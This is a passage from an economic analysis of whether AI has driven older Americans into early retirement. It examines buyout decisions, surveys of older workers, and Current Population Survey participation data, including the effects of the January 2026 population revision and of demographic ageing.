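A retirement can be legally voluntary even if the worker retired mainly out of fear of a layoff. In *Henn v. National Geographic Society* (1987), a case about an early retirement offer to advertising salesmen, a federal appeals court asked whether the workers knew what would follow from each choice, whether the employer had misled them, and whether they could refuse the offer.

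Disney's executives knew that compulsory cuts were coming, and AV Club's joking headline, *Disney wants experienced executives to voluntarily retire before being involuntarily reduced*, describes their position fairly. At Google, at least one earlier round of voluntary offers preceded compulsory layoffs, according to Kommersant. Employees who know this may treat the next offer as a warning.

For the first of the two editors in the previous section, keeping her job is worth $23,320 a year more than retiring. If she plans to work three more years, staying is worth about $66,000 more after discounting. If her job is safe, she would refuse an offer from her employer of 39 weeks' pay, or $54,990, to retire now.

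Now suppose she might be dismissed soon after refusing, with a package half as large. If she thinks the chance of that is about 29% or higher, accepting is the better choice. She accepts and tells her friends and a CPS interviewer that she has retired, although she would have stayed if she had felt secure.

Her decision depends on her own estimate of the risk, which no official record contains. The July round removed 2.1% of Microsoft's jobs, so the average risk there was far below 29%. But the risk varied between divisions, and a worker whose project had just lost its budget could reasonably have thought hers was much higher than average.

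Whether to accept a retirement offer also depends on how much worse the layoff package is. The financial advice firm Avier Advisors compared Microsoft's retirement offer with its standard layoff terms for some senior employees. The severance formulas were similar, but laid-off workers got six months of subsidised health insurance instead of 12, and no five-year extension. Refusing the offer would be fairly low-risk for a 64-year-old close to Medicare, but much riskier for a 60-year-old with an expensive illness.

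Researchers would therefore learn more by asking workers whether they would have stayed if their employer had guaranteed the job for another two years than by asking whether they chose to leave. Judging by their accounts, Michel and Kerns might well have left anyway, whereas Otteson had expected to keep working before the offer came.

### Would they have retired without AI?

Avoiding AI was a real motive for Kerns, and her explanation is hard to interpret as a fear of dismissal or an inability to learn. It is less clear whether AI changed when she retired, because she already planned to leave. AI shortened her career by three months if she would otherwise have left in June instead of March, or by five years if she would have worked until 65. We can't tell from the interviews which is closer to the truth.

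AI and a retirement offer can also together cause a departure that neither would have caused alone. Suppose the editor's job is safe but now requires AI. Learning it would take time worth $9,100, and she would give up $1,000 a year to avoid working with it. Staying for three years is then worth about $54,000, slightly less than the $54,990 offer, so she leaves. She would have refused the offer if her job hadn't required AI, and she would have learned AI and stayed if she hadn't received the offer.

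A worker who retires because of both AI and a buyout could truthfully give a reporter either reason. Michel, who had a retirement offer and was reluctant to learn new skills, may be a real example. A reporter would naturally emphasise the reason that fits the article's topic.

Articles about retirees also leave out people who dislike AI but can't afford to quit, and people who lost a job to AI and are still applying for others. The first group may be large, since 61% of older workers in a survey by the careers site LiveCareer, cited by 10News, regularly drew on retirement savings for everyday expenses. Interviews with retirees are therefore a poor guide to how older workers in general are responding to AI.

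The known departures are also far too few to explain a national trend. About 100 million Americans are aged 55 or over, so each tenth of a percentage point in their participation rate represents around 100,000 people. Even if all of the roughly 2,600 people who took Microsoft's retirement offer were over 55, left because of AI and never worked again, the rate would fall by less than 0.003 percentage points.

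## Surveys of older workers about AI and retirement

Researchers could estimate how common AI-related retirement is by asking a random sample of people whether AI had affected when they stopped working. The surveys Weber and Smith cited covered reasons for retiring, use of ChatGPT, and confidence with technology.

### The surveys in the Journal's article

The AARP figure came from a summer 2025 survey of 5,000 people aged 50 and over. Of those who planned to retire sooner than expected, 25% gave work stress and burnout as a reason. AI can cause stress, as it seems to have for Terry Grimm, who studied 20 hours a week, but so can understaffing or a bad manager. The Journal didn't report whether AI was one of the possible answers. About half of those already retired said they left at least partly because they could afford to.

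The 25% also applies only to older workers who expect to retire early, and they are a minority. AARP has a separate series of surveys on retirement decisions, which is probably not the Journal's source because it had 2,362 respondents in summer 2025. In the summer 2026 wave of that series, 20% of older workers expected to retire later than planned and 46% at the planned time. Even if the other 34% all expected to retire early and a quarter of them blamed stress, that would be only 8.5% of older workers. The real share is probably lower, because some of the 34% may have had no firm plan.

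Weber and Smith drew their evidence on AI use from Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025. Among employed adults, 38% of those under 30 had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 30% of those aged 30–49 and 18% of those aged 50 and over. The gap by education was wider than the gap by age. Among workers with a postgraduate degree, 45% had used it for work, compared with 17% of those with a high school education or less. Few people would take the education gap as evidence that workers without degrees are about to quit over AI, and the age gap is no better evidence that older workers are.

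The third survey, ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Barometer* (2026), looks more worrying. It covers 13,918 workers in 19 countries and dates from September 2025. In relative terms, confidence in using technology had fallen in a year by 35% among baby boomers (aged 61–79) and by 25% among Generation X (aged 45–60). Across all ages, the share of confident workers fell from 78% to 64%, a relative fall of 18%.

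However, ManpowerGroup changed the question in 2026, from confidence in using "the latest technology" in the worker's industry to confidence in using "the AI and advancing technology". An accountant who knows the current tax software well but has never used a chatbot could truthfully have answered yes in 2025 and no in 2026 without becoming less confident. ManpowerGroup attributes the overall drop to the new questions about AI.

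In 2026, 53% of male baby boomers and 42% of female baby boomers were confident with AI and other advancing technology, compared with between 67% and 77% of men and women under 45. But more than 90% of boomers were confident in their ability to do their current jobs, the highest share of any generation. About 80% of boomers thought it unlikely that they would change jobs on their own initiative, twice the share among the youngest workers. Some may not have counted retiring as changing jobs, so this doesn't prove that they intended to stay.

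ManpowerGroup's global averages are also weak evidence about Americans, because all 19 countries have equal weight and US workers account for only about 5% of each average. In the United States, 71% of workers were confident with AI and advancing technology, above the global average.

### Why retirees say they stopped working

When researchers ask retirees why they left, health and money come first. For its summer 2026 wave, AARP surveyed 2,065 people aged 50 and over in May and June, including 1,337 retirees. The most common primary reasons for retiring were:

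- an illness or disability (21%);
- having enough money (21%);
- becoming eligible for Social Security (16%);
- becoming eligible for a pension (15%).

Together these account for 73% of retirees, which leaves 27% for all other reasons, including layoffs, caring for relatives and disliking the job. AI was not among the reasons AARP reported. But retirees asked for their primary reason won't name AI if it only contributed to the decision, as it may have for Jennifer Kerns, who also had stock to live on.

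The Employee Benefit Research Institute, or EBRI (2026), surveyed 1,007 workers and 1,045 retirees online in January 2026, and nearly half of the retirees said they had left work earlier than planned. The Miami Herald's *EBRI found why most workers retire before they're ready* gives the figure as 46% and applies it to people who retired "last year", but EBRI asked retirees in general, including people who stopped work long before ChatGPT was released.

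In EBRI's survey, 41% of those who retired early cited a health problem or disability. Early retirees are 46% of all retirees, so about 19% of all retirees left early because of their health. That is close to AARP's figure of 21% of all retirees.

Korea Daily's *Nearly 1 in 2 Retire Earlier Than Planned* reports that health, caregiving, layoffs and other outside forces accounted for 76% of the early retirements in EBRI's survey. The other 24%, or about 11% of all retirees, would probably include people who chose to retire to avoid AI, along with those who had enough money. But AI-related retirements could fall in either group, because EBRI's list of reasons includes a change in the skills the job required, and a worker who left because of AI might reasonably pick that. A nurse who left over a new records system might pick it too.

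Surveys of this kind would barely detect AI's effect even if it had begun to cause retirements. ChatGPT was just over three years old when EBRI ran its survey. If the retirees in the sample had stopped working at an even rate over the previous 20 years, about 15% of them, or roughly 160 people, would have retired after ChatGPT came out. If AI caused one in 20 of those retirements, the sample would contain about eight such people. That is less than 1% of all the retirees, which is below EBRI's stated margin of error of 3 percentage points.

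The answers also vary a lot from year to year. PLANADVISER reports that the share of early retirees citing health rose by 10 percentage points between EBRI's 2025 and 2026 surveys. Retirees' health seems unlikely to have changed that quickly, so some of the rise probably reflects who happened to answer. With swings this large, a one- or two-point change due to AI would be easy to miss.

### How older workers feel about AI

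AARP has asked older workers three times whether they see AI as a threat or an opportunity. The samples include people aged 50 and over who had a job or were looking for one. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from AARP, and the 2026 figures come from the Miami Herald's *Workers over 55 in AI-exposed jobs face new reality*.

| AI is... | April–May 2024 | February–March 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
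| Only a threat | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| Only an opportunity | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Both | 30% | 31% | 37% |
| *People surveyed* | *919* | *923* | *1,015* |

The fall in "only a threat" between 2025 and 2026 could be chance, but the rise in "both" probably isn't. The combined share who saw at least some threat was 59%, then 58%, then 61%. So there is no sign that alarm rose sharply among older workers in the two years before the Journal's article, even though AI tools improved greatly in that time.

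People leave the sample when they retire, which weakens these figures. If AI had driven out the most worried workers in 2025, the 2026 survey would have shown less worry among those who remained. With only about 1,000 respondents a year, AARP couldn't detect this unless the departures were very common.

Older people aren't more pessimistic about AI than the young. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026:

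| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to affect them negatively over 20 years | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Expect it to affect them positively | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| Not sure | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| Very or extremely confident using chatbots | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| Don't use chatbots | 34% | 39% | 58% | 77% |
| Use chatbots for tasks at work (employed adults only) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |

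The youngest adults use chatbots much more than people over 50 but are also the most likely to expect harm from AI. A survey of how much people use AI is therefore a poor guide to how much they dislike it, and vice versa. People aged 65 and over stand out mainly for being unsure. In every age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Older people's low confidence partly reflects low use, because the percentages include people who have never tried a chatbot. Most of the 42% of people aged 50–64 who use chatbots were at least somewhat confident. About 29% of these users were very or extremely confident and 21% had little or no confidence, compared with 48% and 11% of users under 30.

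Older workers also worry less than younger ones about losing their jobs to AI. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2025, 14% of workers aged 60 and over had this concern, compared with 24% of those aged 30–44 and 23% of those aged 18–29, according to Moneywise's *Workers over 60 are the least worried AI will take their jobs*. A survey by the staffing company Randstad also found that baby boomers were the least worried about AI's impact and about their own ability to adapt, according to Reuters.

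Randstad's and ManpowerGroup's results can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a worker can lack confidence with AI and still not worry about it, especially close to retirement. Suppose everyone had a 3% chance each year of losing their job to AI. A 62-year-old who plans to stop at 65 would face a total risk of about 9% before retiring, while a 35-year-old who plans to work for another 30 years would face about 60%. The older worker would therefore have good reason to worry less.

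The Federal Reserve's question can't rule out that some older workers retire to avoid AI, because people can want to avoid it without fearing that it will take their jobs. Kerns, for example, would presumably have been counted as unworried while she was preparing to leave. The answers do suggest that fear of replacement isn't widespread among workers over 60, and so is unlikely to be pushing large numbers of them to retire before an employer acts.

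### Why not using AI doesn't mean leaving

In several surveys, older workers reported using AI less than younger workers. According to AARP, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that fewer than 18% of workers aged 50–64 used AI at work, compared with nearly 30% of those aged 18–29 and more than 30% of those aged 30–49. The gap also exists among highly educated workers, so older workers' lower levels of schooling don't fully explain it.

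Age is far from the only influence on AI use, however. The Center for Retirement Research cites a study of higher-ranking decision makers in which 42% of those aged 55 and over used generative AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of people aged 50–64 who use chatbots for any purpose rose from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, though a small change in the question may account for part of the increase. In 2026, workers aged 50–64 were about as likely to use a chatbot at work (29%) as workers aged 30–49 had been to use ChatGPT a year earlier (30%). This suggests that older workers are adopting AI later rather than refusing to use it.

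In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, 36% of workers who had never used a chatbot for work said a major reason was that they had no use for one in their job. For 22%, a major reason was that they weren't interested, for 10% that they didn't know how, and for 9% that their employer didn't allow it. Non-users aged 50 and over were more likely than younger ones to say they didn't know how (13% compared with 8%). Pew found no significant age differences for the other reasons.

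This is some of the best survey evidence against the idea that older workers are especially unwilling to use AI, but Pew asked when few people used chatbots at work. Only 12% of employees said at the time that their employer encouraged chatbot use, and half said that their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged it, so a reluctant worker could ignore AI and keep the job. Managers may since have begun to insist on chatbots, even for workers who had never needed one.

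Some workers have little reason to use AI in their jobs. AARP and LinkedIn classify nearly half of older workers as working in roles insulated from generative AI, compared with 42.2% of younger workers, according to the Miami Herald. Generation, an employment charity, found that most mid-career and older workers were undecided about the value of AI tools, and linked this to other research in which experienced workers couldn't see where AI fit into their work. Employers could probably help more by demonstrating a useful task than by just telling workers to use AI.

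Low AI use among older workers can also mislead people who study retirees. Suppose that 18% of older workers use AI, and that users and non-users retire at the same rate. Then 82 out of every 100 new retirees will never have used AI at work, even though AI influenced none of their decisions to retire. A reporter who interviewed ten of them could find eight who had never used it and get the impression that non-users are more likely to retire.

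A useful comparison would need the retirement rates of both AI users and non-users. If 4% of users and 6% of non-users retired in a year, for example, the gap would be worth explaining. But the German pension reform suggests that planning to retire can discourage learning, so researchers would also need to know what each worker planned before AI arrived in the job. None of these surveys of AI use provides that information.

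### Questions that connect AI to retirement

Thrivent, a non-profit insurer and asset manager that sells retirement products, came closest to asking directly whether AI is pushing people into early retirement. Ipsos surveyed 2,032 American adults for Thrivent in June 2026, and 29% of retirees said AI-driven changes to work had negatively affected their retirement, up from 20% in 2025 (Cohen, 2026, *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*).

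The question was about harm to retirement, not its timing, so retirees could agree even if AI hadn't affected when they stopped working. They might have been unable to find part-time work, or a son or daughter might have lost a job and needed money. Some of the 29% who agreed must have had reasons like these. If about 15% of retirees stopped working after ChatGPT came out, as calculated earlier, they would make up only about half of the 29% even if all of them blamed AI.

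The increase since 2025 is hard to interpret too, because retirees had become gloomier about almost everything. Among the causes of harm that Cohen lists, AI rose the least in percentage points:

| Retirees reporting a negative effect from | 2025 | 2026 | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | 57% | 70% | +13 |
| Political instability | 48% | 61% | +13 |
| Global economic conditions | 44% | 54% | +10 |
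| AI-driven changes to work | 20% | 29% | +9 |

AI started from a lower base, so its relative increase was the largest. Still, a general change of mood could explain much of it.

Thrivent also found that 49% of Generation X and 49% of baby boomers expected AI to harm their retirement by reducing the number of jobs, compared with 59% of millennials and 63% of Generation Z. Fewer jobs could force an older worker to leave early, or to work longer because of lower pay. These outcomes have opposite effects on the retirement rate, and the survey question doesn't separate them.

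EBRI asked workers about the possibility that technology or AI would cause them to change jobs. This is a related question, but workers who expect to change jobs may have no intention of retiring.

A better survey would focus on people who have stopped working since 2023. It would first ask when they had planned to retire and why they left, without mentioning AI, because naming it encourages people to say it mattered. It would then ask whether they would have stayed if the job hadn't involved AI, and for how much longer. It should also ask whether their employer had offered them money to leave or threatened to cut the job.

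The survey would have to be large. If AI was decisive for 2% of recent retirees, a random sample of 1,000 of them would give an estimate of roughly 1% to 3%, which is precise enough to tell a small effect from a big one. But if only 15% of retirees are recent ones, finding 1,000 would mean contacting almost 6,700 retirees, more than six times as many as EBRI surveyed. Adding the questions to an existing large retirement survey would be cheaper than starting a new one.

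### Plans and what people go on to do

Retirement plans are a poor guide to when people retire, which limits what we can learn from the simpler approach of asking people who are still working whether AI has changed their plans. In a 2026 study by the insurer Allianz, 80% of respondents expected to delay retirement, but only 5% of retirees had done so, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Most Americans Expect to Retire Later, But Few Likely Will*. Of the retirees, 53% had retired on schedule and the rest earlier than planned.

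Workers and retirees also give different reasons for retiring early, and many retirees describe events they did not choose. PLANADVISER reports that when Allianz asked workers why they might retire early, they most often mentioned more time with family (36%), being financially ready sooner than expected (32%) and reducing stress (31%). People who had retired early most often mentioned health problems that affected their work (30%), and only 21% said they had been financially ready.

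Part of the gap arises because the workers and the retirees are different people. Someone who retired in 2010 faced different prices and pension rules from someone who is 55 today, and today's workers may in fact work longer. People also can't plan for a stroke or a layoff. Some may expect to work until 70 mainly because they haven't saved enough to stop sooner, but their employers may not keep them that long.

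Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Allianz found that 80% of people expected to delay retirement, while AARP found in the same year that only 20% of older workers expected to retire later than planned. The samples differ, but a fourfold gap is a reason not to read much into any single figure about retirement plans, including a future one about AI.

Workers' stated plans, though an imperfect guide to what they will do, have moved towards later retirement since generative AI became common. In a survey of 1,000 US workers by MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé-writing tools, 35% said their expected retirement age had risen over the past three years, more than twice the share who now expected to retire earlier (CPA Practice Advisor, *35% of Workers Have Delayed Retirement as Costs Rise*, 2026). The main reason appears to be financial. Among older workers who were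 delaying retirement, 68% told AARP in summer 2026 that the cost of living was a reason, up from 58% a year earlier.

These figures make it unlikely that AI has caused a general shift towards planning an earlier retirement. It could still be leading some people to plan to retire earlier, while rising prices lead many more to plan to retire later. To learn whether AI changes when people actually retire, researchers would have to survey the same workers repeatedly, starting before their employers introduce AI, and record who leaves, when, and whether their job still existed.

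## National statistics on older people leaving the labour force

The Current Population Survey (CPS), which records what people do rather than when they plan to retire, shows a clear fall in labour force participation among people aged 55 and over since 2020. More than half of the fall came before ChatGPT's release, and an ageing population explains much of the rest, so AI can account for little of it.

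Labour force participation among older people peaked at 40.5% in July 2019, according to Scheid (2026), a journalist at the data company S&P Global. 金融界's *从40.3%降至36.9%，美国高龄劳动参与率走低，财富效应促提前退休* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bank of America research note, gives the rate just before the pandemic. YCharts' *US Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026) lists the official monthly figures from 2022 to early 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026) lists them up to October.

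| Month | Participation rate, 55 and over |
| --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 40.3% |
| February 2022 | 39.2% |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 38.5% |
| July 2025 | 38.1% |
| December 2025 | 37.9% |
| March 2026 (the Journal's figure) | 37.2% |
| July 2026 | 36.9% |
| August 2026 | 37.2% |
| September 2026 | 36.9% |
| October 2026 | 37.2% |

The rate was the same in October as in March, so the decline has not continued since the Journal's article. The rate fell 3.1 percentage points between February 2020 and October 2026, and 1.8 points of that fall came before ChatGPT's release.

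The 37.2% rate is not a record low, because it is above the average for the whole series, which YCharts put at 36.79% in February 2026. The rate rose from the early 1990s until the pandemic, passing 37.3% in July 2005. The July 2026 rate of 36.9% was the lowest since March 2005, according to a second article by Scheid (2026).

### How ageing lowers the rate

Participation drops steeply with age. In June 2026, 66.2% of people aged 55–64 were in the labour force, compared with 19.0% of those aged 65 and over, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What’s Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), by Alexander Bick. The rate for everyone aged 55 and over is a weighted average of the two:

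combined rate = (share aged 55–64 × their rate) + (share aged 65 and over × their rate).

If the older group grows faster than the younger one, the combined rate falls even when people at each age are as likely to work as before. This is a composition effect. Bick's figures for the size of each age group make it possible to calculate how large the effect was in the first half of 2026:

| | Rate, 55–64 | Rate, 65 and over | Share of the 55+ group aged 55–64 | Combined rate |
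| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 66.9% | 18.9% | 39.6% | 37.9% |
| June 2026 | 66.2% | 19.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| December's rates with June's population | 66.9% | 18.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |

The first two combined rates match the official ones. In the last row, participation within each age group stays at its December level, but the combined rate is still 0.6 points lower. So about three-quarters of the 0.8-point fall came from a change in the mix of ages. The rest came from lower participation at ages 55–64, partly offset by a small rise among people aged 65 and over.

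The age mix is changing because of the baby boomers. The largest part of that generation is now 65 to 69, according to an analysis by the economist Jed Kolko that Axios reported. About 38% of people in that age range are in the labour force, compared with only 20% of those aged 70–74. A generation can therefore lower the average participation rate for years just by retiring at the usual ages.

### Ages 55 to 64, and 65 and over

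At any given age, older Americans are more likely to work now than they were a generation ago. Scheid gives these official rates:

| Age | February 2000 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55–64 | 59.9% | 66.7% |
| 65–69 | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| 70–74 | 13% | 20% |

These gains mostly predate generative AI, so they can't rule out a recent reversal, but recent figures for people aged 55–64 show little sign of one. Andrew Biggs, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said this group's participation rate "really hasn't declined" (*Fewer older Americans are working*, Inland News Today, 2026, reprinted from USA Today). EBRI found that people aged 55–59 and 60–64 participated at higher rates in 2023 than in 2019.

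The drop of 0.7 percentage points between December 2025 and June 2026 is a partial exception. It represents about 275,000 of the roughly 40 million people in this age group. Most of the drop happened in June, and Bick points out that the group's rate is volatile and fell by a similar amount in early 2025.

*The Aftermath of the Pandemic Retirement Boom* (Fang, Mohnen and Lee, 2025), an analysis for the Atlanta Fed, shows that labour force participation among people aged 65 and over rose for two decades, dropped sharply in the pandemic and then stayed flat. In July 2026 the rate was still 2.3 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. But it was 18.9% in February 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to YCharts.

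If many people were leaving at 60, as Jennifer Kerns did, the rate for ages 55–64 should have fallen by more than it has. That rate doesn't cover people like Luke Michel and Terry Grimm, who left at 68 and 65. The rate for people 65 and over fell in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. AI could still have held that rate down since then, if it would otherwise have started rising again.

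### The January 2026 revision

Part of the fall in the participation rate in early 2026 came from a change in how the government weights its survey. Each person interviewed represents thousands of others, and the Census Bureau's population estimates determine how many. If the bureau raises its estimate of the number of women over 65, each interview with a woman in that group counts for more, which lowers the rate.

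The government updates these population estimates every January, usually with little effect. The 2026 update raised the estimated number of people outside the labour force by 1.2 million, though the total adult population hardly changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) explains that the Census Bureau switched to new age data from the 2020 census and lowered its estimate of immigration. The new estimates included more women aged 65 and over and fewer men aged 25–54.

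Bick calculates that the January update raised the share of adults who are 65 or older by 0.62 percentage points. The previous three January updates each moved it by at most 0.14 points, and a year of ordinary ageing adds about half a point.

A government shutdown in 2025 delayed the new estimates by a month, which makes their effect easy to measure. In February, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a January rate of 37.9% for people aged 55 and over, using the old weights. In March, it recalculated the January rate with the new weights and got 37.3%. Both figures came from the same interviews, so the weights account for the whole 0.6-point difference (between 0.5 and 0.7, allowing for rounding).

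| Period | Fall in the 55+ rate | Share due to the revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | 1.0 point | about 60% |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | 1.2 points | about 50% |
| February 2020 to March 2026 | 3.1 points | about 20% |

The bureau did not revise its figures for December 2025 and earlier, so comparing them with the 2026 figures shows a sudden drop. In *The stock market may be doing so well that it's causing more* (Fortune, 2026), Ma calls the speed of the decline from December to July "notable". Without the revision, the decline would have been about 0.4 points. In an August article, Scheid writes that baby boomers are leaving their jobs "in droves" and cites the fall of 1.2 points over the year, half of which came from the new weights.

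The change in weights also affects the Journal's figure. With the old weights, the rate in March would have been about 37.8%, half a percentage point above its level in July 2005.

The population estimates used before January 2026 had missed some older people, so the published rate had been too high for some time. If the error built up evenly after the 2020 census, the true rate was falling by about 0.1 percentage points a year more than the published figures showed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* corrects past figures for the whole adult population but not for separate age groups, because the bureau lacks the detail to do this reliably.

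### How much is ageing and how much is behaviour?

Fang and colleagues decompose the labour force participation rate of people aged 55 and over. They divide this population into 312 groups by age, sex, race and education, and estimate each group's participation trend from 1995 to 2019, accounting for unemployment and Social Security rules. They then extend those trends to 2025 as if the pandemic had never happened, and apply them to the population as it actually changed.

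The labour force participation rate of people aged 55 and over fell by 2.9 percentage points between December 2019 and May 2025. Fang and colleagues estimate that 43% of the fall would have happened anyway, mainly because the population was getting older. They attribute the other 57%, which is 1.65 points or about 1.7 million people, to changes in retirement behaviour due to the pandemic.

The 57% is a remainder, though, so it includes anything after 2019 that made older people less likely to work than the earlier trend predicted, whether that was fear of infection, a rising stock market or AI. It also assumes that the trend would have continued. If the long rise in work after 65 was about to level off, some of the 1.7 million "missing" workers would have been retired anyway.

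Kolko attributes the fall entirely to boomers moving into the older end of the group, not to an increase in early retirement, according to Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data*. Some of the disagreement with Fang and colleagues may come from the choice of baseline. If 33% of 67-year-olds worked in 2019 and 33% work today, but the old trend pointed to 35%, Fang and colleagues would count the two-point shortfall as a change in behaviour. A calculation that held each age at its 2019 rate would show no change.

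The January revision also explains part of the difference between the two results, because Fang and colleagues published before it. If the full 0.6 points had already applied in May 2025, the fall would have been about 3.5 points and ageing would explain roughly 53% of it. This correction is rough because population estimates before and after April 2020 start from different censuses.

News reports about older workers often cite two other decompositions, one by Bick and one by the labour market research group Employ America, but both break down the participation rate for everyone aged 16 and over.

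| | Employ America | Bick (St. Louis Fed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | July 2025 to July 2026 | December 2025 to June 2026 |
| Fall in the all-ages rate | 0.80 points | 0.82 points |
| Due to the mix of ages | 0.55 points | 0.49 points |
| Due to lower participation within age groups | 0.25 points | 0.33 points |

Bick attributes 0.35 points of the fall (43% of the total) to the January revision's effect on the age mix, and 0.14 points (16%) to the effect of ordinary ageing on that mix. The other 41% came from changes within age groups, nearly all of it in June, when participation among people aged 25–54 fell by about 0.6 points. Early retirement can't explain a drop at those ages, and their participation rate has since risen from 83.3% in June to 83.7% in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

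People over 55 contributed very little to the changes in behaviour. In Bick's figures, lower participation at ages 55–64 reduced the all-ages rate by about 0.10 percentage points, while people aged 65 and over raised it by about 0.03. Employ America finds that the 65-and-over group lowered the rate by 0.11 points over a longer period, equivalent to about 300,000 people. The results for this group differ partly because the analyses cover different months and Employ America's data are not seasonally adjusted. Either estimate is small for a group of about 65 million.

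### The stock market, slow hiring and the pandemic

Economists have mostly pointed to the stock market to explain any fall in participation that ageing doesn't account for. In a note of 11 August 2026, Bank of America's economists wrote that participation was "collapsing" among older workers and that strong share prices were "partly to blame". Ma reports that Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed had a similar "hunch".

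The mechanism is plausible. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 13.5% between the start of 2026 and early August. A worker with $800,000 in a fund that tracks it would have gained about $108,000, almost a year and a half of pay for the typical older worker in an AI-exposed job. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, told Scheid that such gains are concentrated among baby boomers.

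The timing fits less well. If rising share prices push older people out of work, falling prices should keep them in or bring them back. The article that Inland News Today reprinted says this happened when the market slumped in 2022, but the 55+ participation rate fell from 39.1% in January 2022 to 38.8% in December, though ageing may have hidden a small effect. In the first half of 2026, when share prices were rising, participation rose slightly among people aged 65 and over, the group that can most easily afford to stop working.

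Wealth probably mattered more in 2020 and 2021. Ma cites a 2023 report from the St. Louis Fed that linked the fall in participation in those years partly to rising wealth. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting firm RSM, accepts that some people have retired because of their investments but doubts that this explains such a large decline in available workers. He points out that the US has 27 million more people aged 65 and over than in 2005. Aditya Bhave, one of the Bank of America economists, also said that no single cause explains the fall, according to 金融界.

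Shapiro's second explanation is slow hiring. Monthly hiring was below 4% of employment, so an older person who lost a job faced a long search and might retire instead. Ma also reports San Francisco Fed research showing that unemployed people have become less likely to find work since January 2023, with an especially large decline among college graduates. The researchers suspect "structural forces" rather than an ordinary slowdown. AI could be one of those forces, so slow hiring is the hardest explanation to separate from AI.

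If slow hiring were driving many older people out of the labour force, there should be signs of it among those still looking for work. AARP's *September 2026 Employment Data Digest* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of only 2.6% for people aged 55 and over. About 28% of unemployed people in this age group had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, about the same share as among younger people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — November 2026* (2026) reports that the number of people of all ages who were outside the labour force but wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. Only 328,000 of them were discouraged workers.

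Given these figures, a large hidden group of frustrated older jobseekers is unlikely. There could still be a smaller number of people who, like Ruth in the earlier example, lost a job and later decided to call themselves retired, because none of these measures includes them.

The pandemic explains why the participation rate fell in 2020, but less clearly why it stayed low. Someone who left in 2020 instead of 2022 lowered participation for only two years. By 2025, many of the people who had retired early in the pandemic would have stopped working anyway, yet Fang and colleagues still found a large shortfall. Either a lot of people left many years earlier than planned, or those who reached retirement age in later years also left sooner than the old trend predicted.

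Under the second possibility, AI could have had some effect. But labour force participation among people 65 and over has been roughly flat since the pandemic drop, so AI would have had to start pushing people out at about the same rate as the pandemic's effect wore off. A simpler explanation is that the long rise in work after 65 ended in 2020 and has not resumed.

### How large an AI effect could be hidden?

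The participation rate for people aged 55 and over has fallen 1.6 points since ChatGPT's release, from an average of 38.7% in the last three months of 2022 to 37.1% from August to October 2026. The January revision accounts for 0.6 points of the fall. Fang and colleagues' estimate for 2019–2025 implies that ageing lowers the rate by about 0.23 points a year, or 0.9 points over this period. This rough calculation leaves 0.1 points, or roughly 100,000 people, to be explained by the stock market, slow hiring, AI and all other factors combined.

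The true remainder could easily be zero or several times larger. Between July and October, the rate went from 36.9% to 37.2%, back to 36.9% and up to 37.2% again. Each change represents more than 300,000 people, and it is hard to believe that so many really left and returned from one month to the next, so much of this movement must be survey noise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), even a monthly change in total US employment has to reach about 650,000 for the household survey to reliably distinguish it from chance.

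Averaging several months reduces the noise, but forecasters also disagree about what would happen without AI. Fang and colleagues projected a further fall of 1.6 points by 2030, which would take the rate to about 36.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to drift down to 36.9% by 2034, according to Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, whom Scheid quotes. The two projections differ by at least 0.4 points, or more than 400,000 people. (The rate first touched 36.9% in July 2026, eight years ahead of the official projection, but the new population weights alone had lowered it by 0.6 points.)

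If the errors in the calculation add up to 0.3 points, as much as one of those monthly swings, AI could have reduced the number of older people in the labour force by up to about 400,000 since late 2022 without visibly changing the national rate. That would be about 1% of the 37.7 million people aged 55 and over who were working or looking for work in July. A net reduction of one million would have lowered the rate by almost a full point, which would be easy to see.

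This limit applies only to the net effect, since people who delay retirement because of AI or rising living costs could offset some of those who retire early.

The national rate also spreads any effect over everyone aged 55 or older, including retired people and workers whose jobs have little to do with AI. If 400,000 people had left because of AI, all from the more exposed half of the older workforce, they would make up about 2% of that half in total, or roughly one worker in 200 each year. A gap of that size between more and less exposed occupations would be easier to detect than a change of 0.1 percentage points a year in the national rate.

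## Studies that compare occupations by AI exposure

If AI is shortening older workers' careers, exits from work should have risen more in occupations where AI can do more of the job. In a June 2026 brief for the Center for Retirement Research, Sanzenbacher finds this pattern among workers aged 55 and over since ChatGPT's launch.

### How an occupation gets its exposure score

Researchers usually build exposure scores from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. They rate how well AI can handle each item, then average the ratings for each occupation.

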